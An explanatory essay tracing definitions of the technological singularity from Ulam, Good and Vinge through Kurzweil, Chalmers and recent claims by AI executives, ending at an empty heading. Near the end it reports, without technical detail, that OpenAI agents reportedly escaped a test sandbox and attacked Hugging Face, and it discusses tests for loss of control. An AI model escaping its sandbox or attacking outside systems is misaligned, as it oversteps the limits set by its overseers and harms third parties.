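# The Singularity: competing definitions of the word and of a successful outcome

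## Where does the word "Singularity" come from?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical break in human history caused by technology, in most versions by the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in the early 1980s. In its best-known statement, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Many others have since used the word, sometimes for different events, and they disagree about what would make the outcome good. Some require only that humanity survives or stays in charge, while others want a world whose minds are both more intelligent and more compassionate than ours.

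The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it has fairly exact meanings, and some of the later confusion starts there.

### The word in mathematics and physics

A mathematical singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The usual example is 1/x, which breaks down at zero and is well behaved everywhere else. It is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. When x approaches zero from the negative side, the function falls towards minus infinity. It has no value at zero, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1.

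Some singularities are worse than this one. Multiply 1/x by x and the trouble goes away. At what mathematicians call an *essential* singularity, multiplying by x does not help, however often one does it. The function e^(1/x) has one at zero. Approach from the right and it shoots upwards; approach from the left and it sinks to nothing. If x may also be a complex number, then within any distance of zero, however small, the function comes as close as one likes to every number there is. So there is no sense in asking where it is heading. (The term is worth knowing because it turns up in the first passage that applies the word to history.)

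In physics, a singularity is a place where a theory's equations break down. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts a point of infinite density at the centre of a black hole, where the theory can no longer describe what happens. The event horizon is the boundary around that point from within which nothing can escape. An outside observer cannot see past the horizon, but general relativity still works there and fails only at the singularity. Writers on the technological singularity often confuse a black hole's horizon with its singularity.

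Many physicists do not believe that anything infinite sits inside a black hole. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) explains that they use "singularity" as shorthand for an inner core that nobody yet understands, and expect a better theory to remove the infinity. The first model of the atom had a similar problem. In that model, electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun, and a quick calculation showed that they would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. Taken at face value, the model ended in an infinitely strong attraction over an infinitely short distance. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms were singularities, and some decades later they had quantum theory.

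Hut thinks the same of technological forecasts. Exponential growth in some technology can last a surprisingly long time, but that doesn't justify extending the curve beyond the range where it holds. That seems a fair objection to anyone who expects a literally infinite quantity of something. It is weaker against someone who uses "Singularity" only to predict that our present models will stop working, since that is roughly what Hut thinks a singularity indicates.

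### A conversation between two mathematicians

Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the first electronic computers and died in 1957. In one sentence of the obituary, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He writes that humanity therefore seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

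Ulam gives no date for his conversation with von Neumann. He quotes von Neumann directly in the previous sentence but puts no quotation marks around the phrase about the singularity, so it is not clear which of them chose the word. The letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include the draft that Ulam sent at the end of December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who then directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Ulam apologised for having written it in haste, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. The sentence about the singularity is the same in the draft as in the journal.

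The sentence is about acceleration and what it might do to human life, and it does not mention thinking machines. This fits von Neumann's own 1955 *Fortune* article, *Can We Survive Technology?*, in which he argued that the industrial revolution had always had more territory to spread into and larger political units to absorb its tensions, but was now running out of room on a finite earth.

A page later Ulam makes a remark that throws some light on the metaphor. Von Neumann knew an enormous amount of ancient history, and Ulam thought that it shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". This is the technique by which mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it, and a singularity is a point through which the extension cannot go. Ulam does not connect the two remarks. But for two mathematicians the image would have been quite precise: one can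 continue history forward from what one knows of it, up to a certain point and no further. (Ulam also records how von Neumann's forecasts turned out. Most of his guesses about the Second World War and the events before it were right, and the calamity that he expected almost immediately afterwards did not come.)

### Good's intelligence explosion

The other half of the idea came from computing. In 1951 Alan Turing, who had laid much of the theoretical groundwork for the computer, said he expected thinking machines to soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments; Muehlhauser, 2012). In another passage from that year, he said that even if we could keep such machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, we ought to feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With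 AI?*; Wilks, 2019).

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and at that point an "explosion" will occur. Good (1962) gave a fuller version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

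The version that everybody cites is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The central argument takes up only a few sentences, which Vinge later reproduced. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
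3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault if "better" means better than human designers could manage, since they then follow mostly from the definition. Step 4 needs more argument. A machine that out-designs every engineer will produce better machines than the engineers would, but it may not be able to produce one better than itself, and each improvement may be smaller or harder than the last. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong here, and he had already thought of several ways the process might stall. In the 1962 essay he worried that a selfish machine might not want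 to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He considered the possibility that a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it. If it did, he thought the main hope of an explosion lay with specially bred men and women, who might then find a way through the ceiling for the machines.

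The proviso in step 5 applies only to the claim that people could then stop inventing. Good expects the explosion whether or not the machine is docile. The proviso is also demanding, because the machine must be willing to explain how to control it, and the explanation must be correct. Nearly thirty years later, Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century.

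Good called the process an "intelligence explosion", but the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that people now often call it the singularity. Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to what later writers call a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of thought. In his paper, Good also hints at the unpredictability that others would later emphasize. He writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines, and asks "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

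### Vinge puts the two together

Vinge connected the word to the creation of superhuman intelligence. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". (Strictly, the black hole's horizon blocks the view.) Vinge wrote science fiction himself, and part of his evidence was that writers in the genre could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

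In the same interview, Vinge explained how his view differed from von Neumann's. Both expected a situation that nobody could know in advance. As Vinge read him, von Neumann thought the advance of technology itself would bring this about, while Vinge thought the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than a human being.

The 1993 paper, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, names four routes to that result:

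- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely easier, because it builds on minds that already work. He supposed that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks in any written intelligence test. He had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he was not convinced, because he thought millions of years of evolution had made humans see competition as deadly, and a creature without that past might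 be more benign.

Vinge also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs in kind from a human one. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say how, but he compared the difference to that between dogs and humans. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life.

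Vinge's best case, in which humans become their own successors, is close to the hopes of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the current limits of the human body and mind. A transhumanist anthology reprinted his essay as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), with comments he added in 2003. In them he still said, as he had originally, that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century and gives people a much better chance to plan.

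This still leaves it somewhat unclear what the word refers to. Early in the 1993 paper, the Singularity seems to be runaway change, in which progress becomes much faster and developments that people expected in a million years, if ever, arrive within the next century. (Vinge calls this an "exponential runaway", but an exponential curve has a finite value at every date and so has no singularity in the mathematical sense.) A few lines later, Vinge describes it as a failure of prediction, a point at which we must discard our models. After discussing von Neumann, Vinge gives his own view that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later in the paper, he says the essence is "the intellectual runaway".

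Vinge could be loose about this because he expected three things to happen together: superhuman minds appear, they speed up progress and design their own successors, and lesser minds cannot foresee the result. If all three happen, it hardly matters which one gets the name. But they might not, and Vinge himself describes a case where hardware keeps improving for a while but no superhuman mind ever emerges. People would have spectacular technology and would probably call the period a golden age, but by his account there would have been no Singularity. A superhuman mind might also find that it cannot design a better one, in which case there would be no runaway improvement. Or a soft takeoff might be slow enough for people to forecast each decade of it tolerably well. Even Vinge makes some predictions about what comes after the Singularity, including that the minds there will copy and merge parts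 of themselves and communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech.

Other writers soon used the word even more loosely. The Historical Dictionary's next citation after *Omni* comes from a 1989 piece by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*. The piece gives Vinge a garbled credit and explains Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm us. This explanation leaves out superhuman minds and is much closer to what Ulam remembered of his talk with von Neumann than to what Vinge had called the essence.

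## What different things do people mean by it?

By 2007 the word covered so many ideas that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste". In a post that year on the blog of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted the talk into three schools. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

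### Yudkowsky's three schools

The accelerating-change school holds that technology feeds on itself, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. Its core claim is that the recent past is therefore a poor guide to how much change is coming, though people expect roughly as much as they have seen in their own lives. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive, including artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates.

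Yudkowsky attributes the event-horizon school to Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past and be far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The argument for the strong claim is an analogy with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. You would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. Likewise, you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

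That seems too quick. A weak player can't guess the machine's next move, but can safely bet that the machine will win. So someone who knows what a superior mind is after may be able to predict where it will end up without predicting any of the steps. (If nobody knows what it is after, the strong claim looks a good deal better.)

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is that technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people made smarter by a brain-computer interface would probably use that intelligence to design a better interface. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. The process would then reach superintelligence before it met any physical limit.

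Positive feedback leads to an explosion only if each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. The core claim is only that there is positive feedback, which is true in both cases.

Yudkowsky says that the core claims support one another. He doesn't explain how, but the links are easy to infer. If technology speeds up its own progress, it will improve on human intelligence sooner than most people expect. Better minds would then speed up that progress further. The world these minds build will probably be stranger than anything we could extrapolate from the human past, which is another reason not to rely on that past to predict the future.

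The strong claims conflict over what happens after that point. A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of computing in 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can make this prediction, because it requires guessing what minds superior to ours will choose to build. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is true, the forecast is much too low, because it assumes the pace of human engineers, while the new designers think at the speed of transistors. These two claims also conflict with each other, which Yudkowsky does not discuss. Anyone who says that the ascent will continue to superintelligence is making an important prediction about a future that the event-horizon school calls absolutely unpredictable.

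A person can still combine parts of these definitions without contradiction, for example by using trend curves to estimate when superhuman minds will arrive and refusing to predict anything after that.

People don't fit the schools as neatly as the claims do. Yudkowsky treats the event horizon as the word's original meaning, but the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, thinks Vinge belongs just as much with the intelligence explosion. Danaylov is probably right, since Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. Danaylov also quotes a definition by Smart, supposedly an advocate of accelerating change, in which technology becomes fully autonomous in its own development, more complex than the human mind, or effectively instantaneous in improving itself. That sounds closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to accelerating change.

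Yudkowsky argued that a definition of the Singularity should come with premises and a conclusion to count as a school of thought. The Extropians, an early transhumanist movement, had defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow down. Yudkowsky asked what would make that moment interesting apart from the definition, and what would follow from it.

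### Nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings from the literature, including the one Yudkowsky had rejected. The definitions and proponents in the table below come from Sandberg, and the tests are an interpretation of his definitions.

| Meaning | A proponent | Test |
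|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil | Does technology grow exponentially or faster, and do the economy and society change with it? |
| B. Self-improving technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist | Do better tools shorten the time it takes to develop the next ones? |
| C. Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good | Do smarter systems make themselves or their successors smarter still, again and again? |
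| D. Emergence of superintelligence | The Singularity Institute | Does a smarter-than-human mind exist? |
| E. Prediction horizon | Vernor Vinge | Is there a date beyond which present knowledge no longer supports any forecast? |
| F. Phase transition | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Jesuit philosopher | Has a new form of organisation, such as a posthuman species, succeeded the present one? |
| G. Complexity disaster | Didier Sornette, physicist | Has growing interconnection led to a crisis after which growth follows different rules? |
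| H. Inflexion point | Theodore Modis, physicist and forecaster | Has growth passed its fastest point and begun to slow? |
| I. Infinite progress | Few, if any | Does some rate of progress become infinite at a definite date? |

Several of these can occur without the others, as Sandberg's survey of growth models shows. In the simplest model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. The machines eventually overtake us (meaning D), but nothing has accelerated, so meaning A doesn't apply. Observers might still be surprised. If they notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it, machine intelligence will seem not to change for decades and then to rise suddenly.

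Meanings A and I are closer than they look. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and let it grow at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Starting at X = 1 with g at 2 percent a year, knowledge reaches 2.7 times its original level after fifty years and remains finite at every later date. If φ is 2, growth also begins at 2 percent a year, but X equals 1/(1 − 0.02t) after t years. It reaches 5 after forty years, 50 after forty-nine, and infinity after fifty. Any φ above 1 gives a finite-time singularity, meaning that X becomes infinite at a definite moment.

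Economists generally take that as a reason to reject such equations, and some choose assumptions that rule it out. Sandberg disagrees, arguing that a model can describe the present and the near future well but stop applying before the fatal date, because something it leaves out will intervene. In a later summary, *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) wrote that the most solid finding of these models is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. This finding is about the models, and whether the world has such increasing returns is a separate question.

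Meaning H comes from a different equation, in which knowledge, X, has a ceiling K and grows at the rate r(K − X)X, with r a constant. Growth looks exponential at first, is fastest at the inflexion point, where X reaches half of K, and then fades as X approaches the ceiling. Early on, a forecaster can't easily tell from the data which curve knowledge is following. In this model, the inflexion point is a bit more interesting than Yudkowsky allowed, because it marks a brief passage from almost no technology to nearly all the technology there can be.

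Sandberg adds three distinctions that can apply to any definition on the list. A singularity may be local, when one system or small group pulls far ahead, or global, when the whole economy changes together. It may be fast or slow, and he offers four timescales: those of computers, hardware development, human life and history. People also disagree about whether the important thing is an event at a particular moment or the long process around it.

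These distinctions matter most when two people already agree on one of the nine meanings. Suppose a program in a single laboratory rewrites itself over a weekend until it outthinks everybody. That would be a local, fast intelligence explosion, and it would be natural to call it an event. If machines across the world instead took fifty years to design slightly better machines, firm by firm, the intelligence explosion would be global and slow, and historians might never agree on when it started. In the first case a few people might decide how it goes, if anyone does. In the second there would be time to pass laws, hold elections and reconsider.

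### Kurzweil's law and his date

Most people who know the word learned it from Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defines the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast and has such deep effects that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He calls this period neither utopian nor dystopian. He stresses that growth rates will stay finite and that the changes will only appear to tear the fabric of history, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves. His definition therefore fits Sandberg's meaning A, not his meaning I.

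The argument behind it is the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, stated as a law about evolution in general:

1. An evolutionary process uses the methods that one stage produced to create the next stage, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. Kurzweil counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution.
2. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.
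3. Any particular method runs out of potential sooner or later. A new method then replaces it and the growth continues.

His best evidence is the price of computing. Integrated circuits were the fifth method, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. By his account, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Step 3 needs the most support, because it has to rule out the flattening curve of meaning H. The four replacements are some evidence for it, but they don't guarantee a fifth, and they all come from computing, whereas his law covers all of evolution.

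This definition makes it hard to say when the Singularity begins. Kurzweil speaks of the "knee" of the exponential curve, after which it shoots upwards, but an exponential curve has no knee. Rescaling the axes makes any stretch of it look like any other, so where it seems to turn vertical depends on how the graph is drawn. The threshold must be defined by something other than the curve's shape, such as how fast people can follow what is going on.

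In practice Kurzweil took it from hardware. In a dialogue that he wrote to explain the book, Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, set the date at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a group that researches the future of AI, reconstructs the calculation from the book roughly as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 computations per second, and the world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new hardware will therefore add about 10^26 computations per second.
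2. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26 computations per second.
3. That is not yet the Singularity, because it does not expand our intelligence profoundly enough.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 computations per second, so each year's new hardware will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains. That is the Singularity.

AI Impacts finds no reason to count a factor of a billion but not a factor of one. The figure might give a date by which something disruptive ought to have happened, but it doesn't identify an event. The calculation also depends on the software arriving in time. Kurzweil thought it would, because he believed scientists' understanding of the brain was growing exponentially too.

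In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the date of around 2045 and says that we are on schedule, but he now defines the Singularity as the event in which people merge with AI. He describes them extending their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he writes. He had described the merger in his 2005 book, but there he defined the Singularity by the rapid change that accompanied it. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he also described 2045 as the time when we can think in the cloud as well as in our heads.

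Kurzweil also calls the word a metaphor for our present inability to comprehend such a shift. This brings him closer to Vinge's view, but they still differ. In the 1980s Kurzweil found it hard to look beyond the event horizon, but by 2001 he thought people could say meaningful things about what comes after. In 2005 he compared this to the way physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one.

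Kurzweil has also narrowed the law slightly. In the introduction to the new book, he states it as the idea that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In 2001 he emphasised that a logarithmic graph of the price of computing curved upwards rather than forming a straight line, which was the evidence for step 2 of the law. In the 2024 interview he called the same kind of graph "an absolutely straight line".

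This affects the 2045 date. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the new book as in 2005. That is about one doubling every sixteen months. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have given a factor of about 260,000. The last step of the 2045 calculation needs about thirty doublings between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which would take forty years at the recorded pace. This argument therefore no longer supports 2045, though Kurzweil may have other grounds for the date.

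### Narrower and broader uses

The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, used a much shorter definition, which Sandberg quotes: "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". A 2004 blog post, *The Singularity Institute*, quotes a longer statement of the same idea, under which an enhanced brain or a direct link between brain and computer would count as well as an AI. The Institute also expected the first smarter minds to create still smarter ones, and our models of the future to fail once such minds exist. These are predictions about the Singularity rather than parts of its definition, so creating smarter-than-human intelligence would still count as the Singularity if both turned out to be false.

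That is an advantage, because people can then argue about the predictions without arguing about the word. Michael Anissimov, who also worked at the Institute, complained that other writers had diluted the concept. According to Danaylov, he wanted it to cover only greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress, and not life extension, nanotechnology or flying cars. Even this definition adds to the Institute's by requiring the new intelligence to accelerate progress.

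At the other extreme is Singularity University, which has run courses on "exponential technology" since 2008. The futurist David Wood, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, says its use of the word amounts to the rapid disruption when a new technology overtakes an old one. His example is digital photography, which improved for years from a very low level, disappointing its enthusiasts, and then quickly displaced film. In this sense there have been many singularities, each affecting one industry, and none requires intelligence greater than a human's. Wood thinks the subject is well worth studying but deserves only a small "s".

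His own definition of the Singularity is (1) an unprecedented, radical discontinuity in human history, (2) triggered by the emergence of AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, (3) that takes a relatively short time once it starts, perhaps a decade at most, and (4) has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. He answers the objection that an unforeseeable event can't be called urgent by comparing the Singularity to a nuclear bomb that a terrorist has wired to a radioactive trigger. The explosion will predictably be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen.

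Wood's definition requires all four parts, so it excludes two cases that the Institute would count as a Singularity. In one, superhuman AI transforms everything but takes thirty years to do so. In the other, people improve their own brains until they are superhuman, before any AI is. Wood says his definition fits Vinge's writings, but Vinge allowed for both a takeoff that lasts decades and a biological route.

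### Two attempts to make the claim arguable

Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of the word. In a loose sense, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He adopts a moderate sense, which he considers the core one, where the singularity is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

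The strict sense depends on a separate idea, the speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would happen within four years.

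In this scenario, the designers get faster but not more intelligent. In principle, minds could also become more intelligent without getting faster. If each generation were both 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within those four years. Chalmers remarks that this would truly deserve the name "singularity". The laws of physics presumably rule it out, though he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

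For the moderate sense he defines three grades. AI is artificial intelligence of at least average human level. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, provided that no "defeater" gets in the way:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
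3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries too, if one counts a little more loosely.

Chalmers chose these periods to be conservative, and many advocates expect everything to happen much sooner. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be nearly trivial.

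Because the argument is laid out in premises, an opponent has to pick one to reject. Somebody who thinks that intelligence will hit a ceiling just above ours denies premise 3 and can accept the rest. Somebody who thinks that machines can never really understand anything may not disagree with any premise, because Chalmers measures intelligence here by behaviour. He admits that the argument assumes the intelligence of very different systems can be compared. The argument also leaves out much of what other people meant by "singularity". A timeline that satisfies Chalmers could still be far too slow for Wood, and the premises don't include the claim that the future will be unpredictable.

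In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Moor and colleagues wanted a conjecture that scientists could try to refute, and they challenged economists, computer scientists, biologists, philosophers and others to state exactly what they were claiming. The editors' overview describes two very different scenarios that share the name: software improves itself until it is superintelligent, or humans enhance themselves until they become a posthuman species. In all the accounts, according to the overview, some quantity accelerates and a discontinuity in human history follows. It treats these two features together as necessary and sufficient for a manuscript to be about a singularity.

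The editors' definition is a sensible rule for choosing what goes into a book, but it isn't yet specific enough to refute. The contributors measure acceleration in computations per dollar, economic output, energy flow and lists of evolutionary milestones, and one of these can slow down without the others doing so. The editors also don't specify how abrupt a discontinuity has to be, since they let it last anywhere from a few hours to years.

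What they call the Argument from Acceleration is more useful. It has three premises: technological progress has long been accelerating; there are good reasons to think it will keep accelerating for at least several more decades; and if it does, it will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies. The conclusion is that this transformation is likely. Modis disputes the second premise because he thinks progress that seems to accelerate always levels off. Others criticize the third as an apocalyptic fantasy.

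The Argument from Acceleration makes no claim about superhuman minds, and Chalmers's argument does not depend on accelerating progress, so evidence that bears on one may hardly affect the other. If the price of computing stopped falling, the Argument from Acceleration would be seriously weakened. Chalmers's argument would be much less affected, because he believes the main obstacle to AI is software and he allows centuries for AI to arrive.

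### An invented history

Suppose that technological progress doubles in speed every decade for a hundred years, but that no machine, and no enhanced human, ever exceeds the best human minds in quality or speed of thought. Perhaps there are simply more and more researchers, including billions of machines of ordinary human ability, and their instruments keep improving. By the end, progress is about a thousand times as fast as at the start. The century has brought some 15,000 years' worth of progress at the original pace. (Kurzweil makes the same assumption about the twenty-first century and arrives at about 20,000 years, which is what one gets by crediting each decade with the speed reached at its end.)

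By Kurzweil's 2005 definition this is plainly a Singularity, though he would probably object that it couldn't happen, because people who have not merged with their technology could never keep up such a pace. By his 2024 definition it is not, because nobody's mind has expanded. Singularity University could count hundreds of small Singularities in it. Von Neumann and Ulam might well have recognised what they had talked about, because human affairs could hardly have gone on as we know them.

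Vinge would say that no singularity has occurred, and would probably call the century a golden age. Good's intelligence explosion has not happened, the Institute's smarter mind does not exist, and Wood's trigger is missing. On Sandberg's list, meanings A and B apply, while C and D do not. Meaning E is harder to judge, because Sandberg allows rapid change alone to make the future unpredictable. Nobody in the first decade could have described the inventions of the last, but anybody who knew the trend could have predicted how fast progress would be. Chalmers would find a singularity in the loose sense but not the core sense. The rule in *Singularity Hypotheses* gives an unclear answer, because progress accelerates a lot, but so smoothly that no year stands out as the break.

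In the reverse case, progress continues at its present speed, and machine intelligence rises by the same small amount each year until a machine is slightly more intelligent than any human. It tries to design a better one and fails. By the Institute's definition, the Singularity has happened. The machine counts as Chalmers's AI+, but it does not lead to the AI++ he needs, so his third premise is false. By Wood's definition, the answer would depend on whether an upheaval followed within about ten years. By Kurzweil's 2005 definition, the Singularity has not happened yet.

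## Has the Singularity begun, and by which definition?

In 2025 and 2026 the heads of several AI companies announced that the Singularity had begun. They rarely explained which definition of the word they meant, and at least one changed his meaning from month to month. Readers have to match such a claim to a definition before they can check it.

### Who says so, and what they mean

In June 2025, Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He seems to mean that we have passed a point of no return without noticing, as someone could when falling through the horizon of a very large black hole. The event-horizon meaning of the Singularity, in which nobody can foresee what lies beyond, doesn't seem to fit, because the essay is full of forecasts. Altman expected systems that find novel insights in 2026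 and perhaps robots that do tasks in the physical world in 2027, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

Altman argues mostly from accelerating change. Exponential progress, he writes, looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". But an exponential curve has no point where growth suddenly takes off, so this gives no reason to put the event horizon in 2025 rather than in 1925. The essay also begins an argument for an intelligence explosion. Researchers already use AI to do AI research faster, which Altman calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he grants that this is different from an AI that rewrites its own code without help. So he announces an event horizon, supports the claim mostly with accelerating change, and expects the intelligence explosion later.

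A year later, in July 2026, Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI's own agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, a sceptic, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping a sandbox is only part of a singularity. In his view, the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. That is a reasonable test for loss of control, but it is one more definition of the singularity, and an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense might not meet it, because it could be perfectly docile.

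Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX and also develops AI, made the claim at least four times in 2026:

- In January he said that we had entered the singularity and, according to LaPresse (2026), compared it to an event horizon in the sense of a point of no return. He also spoke of exponential growth, intelligence above the human level and an age of abundance.
- Within a month, Fortune (2026) quoted him as seeing "just the very early stages". He was reacting to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and remarked in the same post that humanity uses less than a billionth of the sun's power. If that was his yardstick, the Singularity is a matter of energy and has a very long way to go.
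- In July he wrote that we were in it, in reply to a post about recent advances and the Hugging Face attack.
- On 22 November he wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, and welcomed everyone to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he named no model and offered no specific evidence.

Only the last of these commits him to a checkable claim, that a superintelligent mind exists. Electrek (2026) points out that Musk predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, would arrive by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026. That is a reason to want better evidence than his word, though he could be right this time.

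The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that neither man had defined the term. He went through the usual definitions one at a time and concluded that none of them fits yet. This is the right approach, but he wrote before the autumn's most striking results.

### What the growth would have to look like

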